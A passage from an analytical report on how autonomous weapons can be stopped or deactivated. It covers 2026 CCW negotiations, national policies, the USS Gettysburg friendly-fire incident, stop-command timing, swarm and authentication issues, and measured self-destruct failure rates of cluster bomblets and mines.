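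Singapore thought the phrase implied constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy and be impossible in its air-defense example. Israel also had serious concerns, and objected even to the chair's weaker wording because it might require a human determination for each use. It argued that the text should set the legal result and let states choose how to reach it. Finland wanted the last few words of the Irish text removed because every weapon has a point of no return, but could accept the rest.

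The positions of Britain and Canada allow for a stop command but do not guarantee one. Britain holds that the law calls for human judgment about the expected effects of an attack, and that armed forces carry out that judgment through many "measures of control", some of which govern people and others the weapon. Its delegate warned against concentrating on a single point in the weapon's life. Canada said that the necessary control may be direct or indirect and may come before or during an attack, depending on the context.

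The ICRC took a middle position, similar to Ireland's but distinct from it. It held that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can sometimes control the effects by choosing an empty area and a short flight. The ICRC found the same idea in Ireland's proposal, and it shared New Zealand's concern that people must act on a judgment as well as make it.

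Singapore's objection doesn't account for Ireland's disclaimer about constant control. Finland's objection is better because "throughout", read literally, includes the last half-second before impact, when no command can help. A duty that ended at the last moment the weapon could be stopped would have solved this, but it would have created another problem, because designers largely determine when that moment comes. A weapon without a communications link reaches it at launch. Any such duty would therefore need a second rule about how early the moment may come, which states like Singapore and Israel don't want.

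The same issue arose in an argument over the order of two words. Earlier drafts had referred to "human judgment and control". Israel disliked the phrase because readers might infer ongoing human control over the weapon's operation, and it welcomed the chair's change to "control and human judgment". Pakistan feared that if "human" described only "judgment", somebody would claim that a machine can control itself. Human Rights Watch asked the group to apply "human" to both words.

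### The adopted text

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, took the paragraphs on control into informal talks on the evening of 3 September. His revised draft of that morning already omitted a paragraph on manufacturing autonomous weapons, among other things. The corresponding provision in the December text was that states shall refrain from manufacturing or acquiring LAWS that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the omission. It matters for stopping weapons because the ability to stop a weapon has to be present before it leaves the factory.

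The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch described the report to a preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By that account, it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", specifies how people exercise them, and includes relevant measures. The report therefore keeps the inverted word order and uses a legal phrase that the United States had suggested.

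The final wording on deactivation is harder to trace because the public record of the debates ends before the clause was agreed. The text was still unfinished at the last formal meeting before adoption, and the chair sent delegations back to the room used for informal talks. None of the proposals from 1 September is therefore safe to quote as the adopted version. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

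A statement that Türkiye put on record that day suggests limits on how far the report can be relied on. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understands paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person authorized earlier. It interprets "must" in the text as reflecting only duties that a state already has.

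Under this last reading, the report does not create a duty to make weapons stoppable for a state that did not already have one. Other governments may read the text more broadly, but, as France pointed out, it isn't a treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding instrument.

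### The Review Conference of November 2026

The review conference had to decide whether those negotiations would start. It opened in Geneva on a Monday in mid-November with Russia blocking the agenda. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that a large majority supports.

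The conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its legal status. The work will continue until 2028, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, and the expert group is to recommend whether the result should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

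Russia had explained in September that it considers existing law fully applicable to weapons that use artificial intelligence, sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, and expects such weapons to bring humanitarian advantages. It regards human control as important for complying with the law but would let each state decide the forms and methods of that control. A state with this view would not welcome a treaty clause on deactivation, even if all its own weapons could be deactivated.

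The outcome angered campaigners, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. He called it an empty agreement that would drag out discussions for years. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to hold discussions would not resolve any of the outstanding issues.

Britain had argued instead for preserving the broad consensus behind the September report and keeping the work inside the CCW. This position has some merit. States that want to move faster can negotiate elsewhere by majority, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A rule on stopping weapons negotiated that way would bind mostly the states that already accept it. But consensus has so far produced text that the most reluctant members can read as adding nothing, and two more years of negotiating by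 consensus may well have the same result.

### National and voluntary rules

For now, whether anyone can stop an autonomous weapon depends mostly on the policy of the army that buys it. The table compares the main policies and proposals with the mine treaties and the December draft.

| Rule | Who or what must stop the weapon | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907), drifting mines | The mine itself | Within an hour after the person who laid it loses control | Treaty, if every belligerent has joined |
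| Amended Protocol II (1996), scattered anti-personnel mines | The mine itself | Within 30 days, with a backup by 120 days | Treaty, for its members |
| Amended Protocol II (1996), scattered anti-vehicle mines | The mine itself, to the extent feasible | When it no longer serves its military purpose | Treaty, for its members |
| CCW rolling text, 18 December 2025 | A person, the weapon itself, or both | "In a timely manner" for a person; no set time for the weapon | None |
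| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The weapon itself; operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating functions | When the weapon cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended | Internal order |
| NATO's principle of governability (2021) | Left open | When the system shows unintended behavior | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Left open | When the system shows unintended behavior | Voluntary |
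| China's working paper (2022) | People | At any time | Proposal |

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the most detailed of the national rules. The 2023 version requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Developers must also give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

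This requirement is firmer than anything the United States would accept in Geneva, since the duty to end an engagement has no exception for what is feasible. But the weapon itself stops when it reaches limits that people set earlier. The directive does not require a link that lets an operator call off the attack within those limits, so a munition with a good timer, an accurate map and no radio could pass. The directive also binds only the Pentagon, whose leaders can waive parts of the approval process in an urgent case and can rewrite the policy without asking another country. That probably helps explain why the United States accepts strict wording at home but insists on "feasible" in an international text.

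China has at times proposed a much more demanding test. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons, which states should ban, from acceptable ones, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time. One mark of an unacceptable weapon was that nobody could terminate it once it had started.

On its own, that criterion would rule out any munition without a link. But China listed it with four others: lethality, a complete absence of human control during the mission, indiscriminate killing, and the ability to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must meet all five to be unacceptable, the ban covers almost nothing that an army would want to build. In September 2026, China defended deactivation "as needed" and objected to clauses that might lead to constant human control, a position that falls far short of requiring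 that a weapon can be suspended at any time.

The voluntary rules have wider support. More than 50 states, though not China or Russia, have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under the declaration, which covers military AI in general, endorsing states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. NATO's principle of governability, from its 2021 AI strategy, is nearly identical, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI contain the same idea.

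"Unintended behavior" makes sense as a trigger for stopping a machine that malfunctions, such as a drone that starts to attack outside its area, but it does not cover most of the situations in which Article 57 requires people to cancel an attack. At Grdelica the first bomb went where the crew had aimed it, but a train had arrived. A loitering munition that dives into the correct radar while an ambulance stands next to it is also behaving as intended. An army could fully comply with the declaration and the NATO principle even if its operators could shut down a weapon only when it malfunctioned.

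## How a stop command reaches a weapon in use

Stopping a weapon by command takes five steps. Someone notices a reason to stop, and someone with the authority to stop the attack decides to do so. An operator sends the command. The weapon receives it and checks that it is genuine, and then the weapon changes what it is doing. If any step fails or takes too long, the attack goes ahead.

Several of the steps needed to stop an attack failed in the Red Sea shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The captain decided to fire, so the attack was not autonomous, but stopping it required much the same steps.

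According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a lawyer with the carrier strike group noticed at 11:25 p.m. that a supposed cruise missile was showing as friendly. A call then came over a voice circuit: "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then, both missiles fired at the jets had finished their flights. The crew of the first jet had ejected just before the missile reached them, and the second missile had passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

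The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second crew saw the first jet explode before they saw the cruiser launch a missile at them. A cease-fire order might therefore have spared the second jet, but it would have had to come within about a minute of the first warning.

### Where a stop command can fail

The people who notice a reason to stop often can't act on it. The aircrews knew what was happening as soon as the missiles turned toward them, but the sailors on the cruiser did not, partly because the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft was faulty and, as The War Zone reports, the watch on duty didn't know about the fault. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been down for about three hours that evening.

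If a munition carries a camera, the operator needs a working video link to notice a reason to stop. American forces lose this link often enough to have code words for it, listed in ALSSA's multi-service *Brevity* (2025). HOLLOW means the video has been lost, and EXPECT HOLLOW means a maneuver or the terrain will probably interrupt it. Even with a good picture, the operator may miss an ambulance at the edge of the frame.

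Deciding to stop the weapon can then take a long time if the person who noticed the problem must persuade a superior, who must ask someone else. On the cruiser, few people even tried to persuade anyone. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed crew members up and down the chain of command for failing to spot warning signs or voice concerns. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) calls this a "lack of forceful backup". One remedy is to let far more people order a stop than can order an attack. On shooting ranges, for example, anyone who sees a danger may call a cease-fire, and everybody obeys before asking why.

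A stop command may not arrive, or the recipient may misunderstand it. The crew aboard the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. An answer of ROGER, as ALSSA defines it, means only that a transmission has arrived, not that anyone will comply. A munition's automatic acknowledgment likewise shows only that the message arrived. To know that the munition has turned away, the operator needs a second report or a picture.

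Stop commands also differ in how they treat missiles already in flight. Under CEASE FIRE, a crew stops shooting but lets those missiles continue to their targets. CEASE ENGAGEMENT works the same way but applies to one specified target. HOLD FIRE is an emergency order to stop firing at a target and destroy the missiles already on their way to it. Once the second missile had left the cruiser, only HOLD FIRE could have helped the jet. Yet the list marks HOLD FIRE as having different American and NATO meanings. BITTERSWEET, the warning that friendly fire may be about to happen, is not a NATO term. An American officer who uses either term with an allied ship could lose several seconds explaining it.

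To receive a stop command, a munition needs a working receiver, a signal path and the right cryptographic keys. The path is harder to maintain over longer distances. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* page lists a basic range of more than 40 km for this American loitering munition, and relays that can extend it toward 90 km. Each relay is another device that must be working for a stop command to reach the munition.

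Finally, the weapon has to respond. Its software must put a stop command ahead of whatever else it is doing, including the last part of an attack. Its fins or rotors then need enough time and height to change its path. The designers must also have decided what the weapon does after it is stopped, since a munition at 200 meters with a live warhead still has to do something.

### What each form of stopping leaves behind

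The table uses "hold fire" in its ordinary sense of refraining from shooting. It lists the American emergency order under destruction in flight.

| Form of stopping | What changes | What it leaves behind | Weapons that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The weapon does not begin an attack | A loaded weapon and an intact target | Guns, launchers and drones whose crews can reach them |
| Cease fire | The weapon fires no more shots | Shells and missiles already in the air | Weapons that can fire more than once |
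| Abort and return | The munition breaks off, then circles or flies home | A live warhead and a shrinking supply of fuel | Munitions with a link; only some can land |
| Steer to empty ground | The munition explodes somewhere else | A crater, possible fires, and danger to anyone the operator has not seen | Munitions that people can guide after launch |
| Disarm | The warhead does not explode on impact | A heavy object falling at speed, then an unexploded bomb | Munitions with a fuze that accepts commands in flight |
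| Destroy in flight | The munition blows itself up | Falling debris | Mainly air-defense missiles with a destruct command |

The crew of a ship's Phalanx gun can keep it from firing or make it stop, and they are close enough to do so without a radio. But they cannot recall rounds already fired. The gun fires thousands of rounds a minute, so each second of delay puts dozens more in the air.

The Switchblade 600 has an abort function that its manufacturer calls "wave-off". Seapower reports that operators can use it "at any time" if they see non-combatants too close to the target. The company's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), adds that operators can then commit the munition to an attack again. An operator who is unsure can therefore break off, look for another minute and still use the munition, provided that enough of its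 40 minutes of flying time is left. There must be some point in the dive after which the munition can no longer pull away, so "at any time" can't be literally true.

A person must arm the Switchblade before it attacks, so in normal use it works by consent and is not an autonomous weapon. Engineers could fit the same function to an autonomous weapon. LOCAAS, the launcher-hunting missile, had no data link. CNAS says a link could have solved the problem of what the missile should do when it could not finish its attack as intended, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

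Operators can redirect some missiles and bombs after launch. A laser-guided weapon follows the laser spot, which the crew can move. ALSSA lists SHIFT as the order for moving a laser or aim point, for instance from an offset position onto the target. The crew can also move the aim point off the target and onto a field. American crews sometimes appoint a second aircraft, the GOALIE, to take over guidance if the first aircraft's equipment fails after release. This backup is meant to ensure that the weapon hits, but the second crew can also use it to steer the weapon away from the target. Later versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile can receive a new target by satellite during a flight that may last more than an hour.

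To steer a munition to empty ground, someone has to know where that ground is. If the operator's camera has been pointing at a tank for the last minute, it may not show the field beside it. A good plan would identify, before launch, a place to send the munition if the attack is called off.

Disarming a munition in flight has two drawbacks. The munition can still kill someone it strikes, since a Switchblade 600 weighs about 15 kg and at 160 km/h has as much energy as a small car moving at 18 km/h. Its explosive also remains on the ground for a child or a bomb-disposal team to find. Destroying the munition in flight gets rid of most of the explosive but scatters fragments over anyone below, which is a much more serious concern over a town than over the Red Sea.

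### The time budget

A stop command works only if

noticing + deciding + sending + acting ≤ time left until the last stopping moment.

"Acting" is the time the weapon needs to check the command and begin to respond. The time left runs from when the reason to stop appears, which may be well after the attack has begun.

Suppose a loitering munition begins its dive 1,500 meters from its target at 50 meters per second, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. If nobody can usefully change its path in the last 3 seconds, a stop command must take effect within the first 27. An operator might need 8 seconds to notice an ambulance beside the target and 10 to decide what to do. The command might then take 2 seconds to reach the munition, which needs 1 more to act on it. The whole process takes 21 seconds, so the munition turns away with 6 seconds left and the people in the ambulance survive. But if the operator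 must spend another 15 seconds getting a superior's permission, the total is 36 seconds and the munition hits. It also hits if the ambulance arrives 10 seconds into the dive, because only 17 seconds remain to complete the 21-second process.

The 3 seconds at the end depend on how sharply the munition can turn and how far away it has to land. To land 50 meters to one side in 3 seconds, it must accelerate sideways at about 11 meters per second squared, slightly more than the acceleration of gravity (½ × 11 × 3² ≈ 50). If the warhead is dangerous out to 100 meters, the munition must move twice as far, which takes a little over 4 seconds at the same acceleration. A munition with a bigger warhead must therefore be stopped earlier, even if it flies the same way.

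Real munitions may allow much less than 27 seconds. AeroVironment lists the Switchblade 600's normal operating height as below 700 feet (about 210 meters) and its dash speed as more than 100 miles per hour (about 45 meters per second). At that height and speed, a vertical dive lasts roughly 5 seconds and a dive at 30 degrees below the horizontal lasts about 9, so the operator has to do almost all the useful monitoring while the munition is still circling.

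The second case is an air-defense gun on a ship. A missile 5 km away that approaches at 680 meters per second, about twice the speed of sound, arrives in a little over 7 seconds. If the gun must hit the missile at least 1 km out so that the wreckage doesn't strike the ship, it has 5.9 seconds to do so. Shells averaging 1,000 meters per second take 1 second to travel that 1 km, so the gun has to open fire within 4.9 seconds. If the radar and software take 2 seconds to detect and classify the missile, the crew have just under 3 seconds to veto the shot.

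In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Brennan Deveraux (2026) of the US Army War College uses missile defense to argue that humans play their part mostly before such an engagement begins. He accepts that crews can override the machine before launch, but doubts that this matters much when the whole sequence takes seconds. He thinks the important decisions are when to activate the system and what limits to set.

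He is right about a real missile, but a crew usually needs to stop the gun from shooting at something else, and most other things are slower. A friendly jet flying at 250 meters per second takes 20 seconds to cover the same 5 km, and an airliner or a helicopter takes longer. The crew may therefore have more than 7 seconds to catch the mistake they most need to catch. They lose much of this extra time when a jet and a missile arrive together.

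Designers and commanders can give a stop command a better chance of arriving in time. A faster link or a simpler chain of authority reduces the time needed to issue and deliver the command, while a slower approach, a longer circle before the dive or a more agile airframe extends the time in which the weapon can still be stopped. A commander can also make the decision earlier, for instance by taking a ship's gun out of automatic mode whenever friendly aircraft are due back, so that the crew don't have to react faster than the gun.

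### Stopping a group of weapons

An operator watching a single munition knows which machine to stop, but this is harder to know when weapons divide the work among themselves. CNAS expects future munitions to share target information, coordinate their strikes after launch and compensate for any that enemy defenses shoot down.

The last of these abilities makes an attack harder to stop. If the operator sees a bus next to a target and aborts the drone heading for that target, the rest of the group may detect only that a drone has dropped out and the target is still standing, and send another. To prevent this, the software has to distinguish a drone that a person called off from one that the enemy destroyed.

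In ALSSA's list of American code words, SKIP IT means that one particular platform must not engage a target, while CEASE ENGAGEMENT means that air-defense units must stop action against it. A group of cooperating weapons needs a command like CEASE ENGAGEMENT, attached to the target or the place, so that it applies to any drone that might take over the task. The drones must also identify targets consistently, because if two of them have given the same truck different numbers, one may obey the command while the other continues the attack.

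A stop command has to reach every drone in a group that could attack. Suppose each of 40 drones independently has a 98% chance of receiving the command in time. The probability that all 40 receive it is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%, so more often than not at least one drone continues. If the operator has time to send the command twice and the attempts are also independent, the probability rises to about 98%. In practice, failures tend to occur together, because a hill or a jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the second.

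CNAS argues against requiring a stop function everywhere, using the CBU-105 bomb as an example. The bomb releases 40 charges that attack within seconds, and CNAS says that letting people permit or abort every attack would take 40 operators. That is true of the final seconds, but one person with a link to the bomb could in principle prevent the release, which is the last chance to stop all the charges together. CNAS itself suggests building in points, where feasible and valuable, at which a controller reviews an automated sequence and decides whether to stop, continue or change it. The release of the charges would be a natural place for such a point.

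Deveraux imagines a more flexible "minefield from the sky", made of loitering munitions that wait over a stretch of ground. Operators could shut it down temporarily to let friendly or neutral traffic through, or move it elsewhere. He thinks a commander could do this without fear of leaving unexploded munitions behind. That holds only for drones that receive the command and have enough power left to fly home or to a place set aside for destroying them. He also recommends such weapons for areas with poor communications, where a shutdown command is least likely to reach all of them. The design therefore also has to cover what they do when the link fails.

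Deveraux wants digital systems to account for every scattered munition that has been activated, including those that never found a target. Without such systems, an operator who shuts down a group of 40 and sees 38 return cannot tell whether the other two crashed or are still searching for targets.

### Protecting the stop function from the enemy

An enemy who could fake a stop command could switch off the weapons attacking them, so a stop function needs at least as much protection as the rest of the link. AeroVironment advertises encrypted control for the Switchblade 600, and Deveraux notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for technical safeguards against hacking.

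Encryption by itself only hides a message's contents. The weapon must also verify who sent the command, that nobody has altered it, and that it is not a recording of an earlier genuine command. Machines can usually check all this in a fraction of a second, but people on a voice radio need longer. ALSSA warns that its code words only keep messages short and provide no security. A listener who doubts a caller can say AUTHENTICATE and wait for the right coded reply. The code word GINGERBREAD warns others on the channel that somebody may be imitating a friendly voice.

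An enemy could fake a call to stop firing, so a crew under missile attack cannot hold fire indefinitely every time it hears one. But the crew also cannot spend 20 seconds on a challenge and reply while a missile is chasing a friendly jet. Ground and naval gunners have an order, CHECK FIRING, that pauses their fire immediately and lets them decide afterwards whether to resume. The same sequence would suit many autonomous weapons, which would pause on a plausible command and then verify it before either resuming or returning home.

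How strict the check should be depends on how much harm each kind of error could do. A very strict check will sometimes reject a genuine command because the signal was damaged or a key was out of date, while a lax one will let in false commands. For a loitering munition over a road, a false stop usually means a wasted flight, but a rejected stop may kill the passengers of a bus, so the designers should make the check less strict. For a gun that protects a ship with 300 people aboard, a false stop during an attack could be disastrous.

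Commands that restart an attack or choose a new target need tighter protection than an abort. An enemy who forges an abort can save a tank, but one who forges a new target could direct the munition at a hospital or the troops who launched it. The Switchblade's ability to attack again after a wave-off is valuable partly because an operator who aborts over a false alarm can still resume the attack, but designers should not let everyone who can call the munition off also send it back in. Forgery is a greater risk with groups of drones, because a single command that lets an operator conveniently stop 40 drones would also let an enemy who forged it stop all 40.

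### When stopping does harm

Stopping an attack can kill people. A munition that an operator steers away from a bus may land on a farmhouse. Soldiers about to be overrun may die if an operator aborts the strike that would have saved them. If an air-defense crew destroys its own missile in flight and the target was hostile, the target may go on to attack.

Suppose, in the last case, that an officer thinks a target is equally likely to be a friendly jet with two people aboard or an enemy missile, and that if it is a missile, stopping the interceptor gives the missile a one-in-four chance of getting through and killing 20 sailors. On average, stopping then saves 1 life (0.5 × 2) and loses 2.5 (0.5 × 0.25 × 20). Counting lives alone, the officer should stop only if the chance that the target is a jet exceeds about 71%. But if the alternative to a missile is an airliner with 290 people aboard,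 the number who died when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the threshold falls below 2%. The numbers other than the 290 are invented, but this rough calculation shows why no single rule about when to stop would suit every weapon and place.

These harms are a reason to use a stop command carefully, but not a reason to go without one, because an officer who has the command can decide not to use it. The harms also depend on how the weapon is stopped. An operator who can make it circle, divert it to a field or destroy it in the air will find a safe option more often than an operator who has only one way to stop it.

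CNAS raises a more serious objection, calling a blanket requirement for real-time supervision, with the ability to deactivate a weapon in all instances, "neither realistic nor desirable". It fears that commanders would respond by using less precise, unguided weapons, which could do more damage to civilians. A communications link also costs money, and an enemy may be able to detect or interfere with it.

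A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would make unguided weapons such as artillery shells the easier choice. But commanders would still have a duty to choose means that minimize civilian harm, so they could not use worse weapons just for convenience. CNAS also wants commanders to take appropriate action if they learn that a weapon may be operating contrary to its expected performance or to the law of war. If the weapon is a munition already in the air, it is hard to see what they could do unless somebody can stop it.

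The objection succeeds against a rule that every weapon must be stoppable at every moment. Nobody should have to fit a stop function that works during the last seconds of a CBU-105 charge's flight. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only munitions that circle for 40 minutes, because several of these already carry the necessary link to send video to their operators.

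## Weapons that stop without a command

If a hill, a jammer or a strike on the control station cuts off the operator, only a mechanism built into the weapon or a limit set before launch can stop it. A timer can end the search, a fuze can destroy the munition, or the software can break off the attack when it loses contact. These measures cannot respond to what someone has just seen at the target.

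### Limits on time, area, targets and attacks

A time limit is the most dependable kind of automatic stop, because it needs only a clock, which the enemy can't jam. It also limits how far the weapon can travel. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that flies for up to an hour at 60 km per hour and strikes without human intervention. If only its flight time limited it, the drone could attack anywhere within 60 km of its launch point, an area of about 11,300 square kilometers. A ten-minute timer would cut the radius to 10 km and the area to about 314 square kilometers.

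An area limit can be much tighter, but it works only if the weapon's position data are right. Near a front line the enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation, and a munition with a wrong position may cross its boundary without triggering the limit. American test ranges face the same problem with stray missiles. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) allows an onboard computer to end a flight that breaks preset safety limits, but treats the satellite receivers, antennas, inertial sensors and batteries the computer relies on as part of the safety system. The computer may replace the usual radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. Weapon designers could apply this approach by treating the loss of a reliable position as a reason to stop.

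The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons originally required only a time limit. The 2023 version added an area limit, and Paul Scharre of CNAS concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still gives both limits as current policy, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that an update of the directive is pending.

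A limit on target types depends on how well the weapon can recognize them. A known model of radar emits a distinctive signal, but a truck carrying ammunition looks much like one carrying flour. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects inside a defined perimeter. Combining these limits is sensible because they fail for different reasons. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the perimeter may still keep the weapon away from the farm.

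A munition that destroys itself when it strikes can attack only once, so a limit on the number of attacks matters mainly for guns and for groups of weapons. If each of 40 drones may attack once, the group may attack 40 times. Limiting the group to ten attacks would require the drones to share a count over a link that the enemy may be jamming, so it is simpler to arm only ten of them.

### What is left when the time runs out

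After a time limit ends the weapon's search, its warhead is still live. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the mine protocol known as Amended Protocol II, provides three mechanisms for dealing with the warhead: self-destruction, self-neutralization and self-deactivation.

Only self-destruction gets rid of the explosive. A mine with a flat battery looks the same as a live one, so deminers still have to treat it as live. An anti-handling device detonates a mine when someone tampers with it. The protocol also bans fitting a self-deactivating mine with such a device if the device can still work after the mine itself has stopped functioning.

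For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the technical annex sets two figures. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and after 120 days no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine. If self-destruction performs only as well as the annex requires, the backup has to meet this condition:

0.10 × (share of the remaining mines in which self-deactivation also fails) ≤ 0.001

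The share can therefore be at most 1%. Out of 10,000 mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to be live after a month and up to 10 after four months. Between those dates, as many as 1,000 can still kill someone.

The 1% applies to mines whose self-destruct has already failed, which makes it a harder test than it looks. A manufacturer would naturally test the batteries on ordinary mines, find that 1% fail to run down in time, and multiply that by the 10% self-destruct failure rate. That is valid only if the two failures are independent, so that a mine whose self-destruct has failed is no more likely than any other to have a faulty backup.

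The two mechanisms do not fail independently if a single fault can defeat both. A fault that stops the timer, for example, might also reduce the current it draws, so the battery would last longer than intended. If just 1% of 10,000 mines had such a fault, 100 would still be live after 120 days, ten times the permitted number, even if the backup worked in all the others.

### Measured failure rates

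The best evidence on shared causes comes from the M85, a cluster bomblet scattered by artillery shells. It should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a slow-burning delay should set it off shortly afterwards. Several governments and manufacturers claimed that fewer than 1% of such bomblets failed. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined what remained of the M85s Israel used in southern Lebanon in 2006 and estimated a failure rate of about 10%. At the three sites with the firmest data, the rate was 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

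Norway's tests of the same bomblet in 2006 help to explain the gap. The impact fuze failed to set off 130 of the 9,408 bomblets fired onto hard gravel, and the self-destruct mechanism set off only 26 of those, leaving 104 duds. The mechanism therefore reduced the failure rate by a fifth, from 1.38% to 1.11%.

Most of those duds had never fully armed, often because they were damaged as they left the shell, and an unarmed M85 can't explode by either route. The two routes also share a detonator. Among the 35 bomblets in which the self-destruct mechanism had a real chance to work, it failed in nine, or 26%. The actual dud rate was three times the roughly 0.36% expected if the two routes failed independently (1.38% multiplied by 26%).

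The hard gravel also made the result look better. It set off almost every impact fuze, so the trial tested the backup only 35 times. On mud or thick vegetation, many more bomblets would have depended on the backup. King and colleagues also found that stronger propellant charges produced more duds, because they spin the shell faster and put more strain on the fuzes.

An M85 bomblet is released from a spinning shell with many others and has a cheap mechanical fuze. A loitering munition flies more gently, and its operators can run electronic checks before launch, so the M85's 10% failure rate does not predict how often drones will fail. The finding that does apply to drones is that good test results, even honest ones, were a poor guide to how the bomblets would perform in war.

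Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study with a *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) after Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions. The charity, which clears unexploded bomblets and opposes their use, rejects claims that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat, and adds that even that rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. Drones used in large numbers would pose the same problem. If a million drones had self-destruct mechanisms and a tenth of the drones needed to use them, a 1% failure rate would leave 1,000 live warheads on the ground.

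The record for mines is more disputed. GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, reported in 2002 that American forces had used 117,634 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, the reported failure rate of 0.01% implied about 12 duds. But a clearance contractor found 1,977 duds in one of seven sectors of Kuwait.

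In its reply to GAO, the Department of Defense disputed these figures, complaining that the auditors had confused mines with other unexploded munitions and so made the mines look less reliable. The objection has some merit, since GAO itself found casualty records that listed the same object as a mine in one place and a cluster munition in another. But more than 99% of the contractor's finds would have to be something other than mines to reduce the count from 1,977 to 12.

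American test ranges require flight termination systems to have a predicted reliability of at least 99.9%, with 95% statistical confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Nobody runs that many, and the Range Commanders Council instead accepts compliance with its rules on design, component testing and checks before flight.

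Many of these rules exist to keep failures independent. The standard normally requires two chains of components, mounted as far apart as possible, with separate batteries, cables and connectors. No fault elsewhere in the vehicle may disable them. If each chain fails 3% of the time and no single event can disable both, they will fail together 0.09% of the time. This protection adds weight and cost, which matter much more on a cheap attack drone than on a large missile under test.

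### What the weapon does when the link is lost

A munition may stop receiving signals because the enemy is jamming them, the operator is dead, or it has flown behind a hill. The software can't distinguish these causes, so designers have to choose how long it waits before treating the link as lost and what the munition does then.

| Response to a lost link | What it requires | Military cost | Danger that remains |
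|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Navigation that works without the link, and fuel for the journey | Up to half the weapon's reach | A live warhead arrives among the people who launched it |
| Wait | Fuel to circle until contact resumes | Less time to search, and more exposure to enemy fire | The weapon still needs another response when fuel runs low |
| Become harmless | A reliable fuze or self-destruct mechanism | A lost munition each time the link fails for too long | Debris, or an unexploded warhead |
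| Carry on | Software that can find or follow the target | Few lost attacks | Nobody can call off the attack |

Designers can combine these responses to a lost link. A munition might circle for three minutes and then, if contact doesn't resume, fly to a disposal site chosen before launch and destroy itself there. Circling should come first because it is reversible and many interruptions last only a few seconds.

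An armed drone that falls out of the sky can still do harm, because its warhead comes down wherever the drone happens to be. Euromaidan Press describes a Russian jammer meant to cut Starlink satellite connections over about 20 square kilometers, which could make a remotely piloted drone crash.

The Department of Defense adopted a partial version of "carry on" in its 2012 directive. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle loses contact, it may still attack a target that an authorized operator had already selected, but it must not choose and attack any others. This rule prevents a remotely controlled weapon from becoming autonomous when the link is lost, but it does not protect civilians who arrive beside the selected target afterward.

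### Permission that expires

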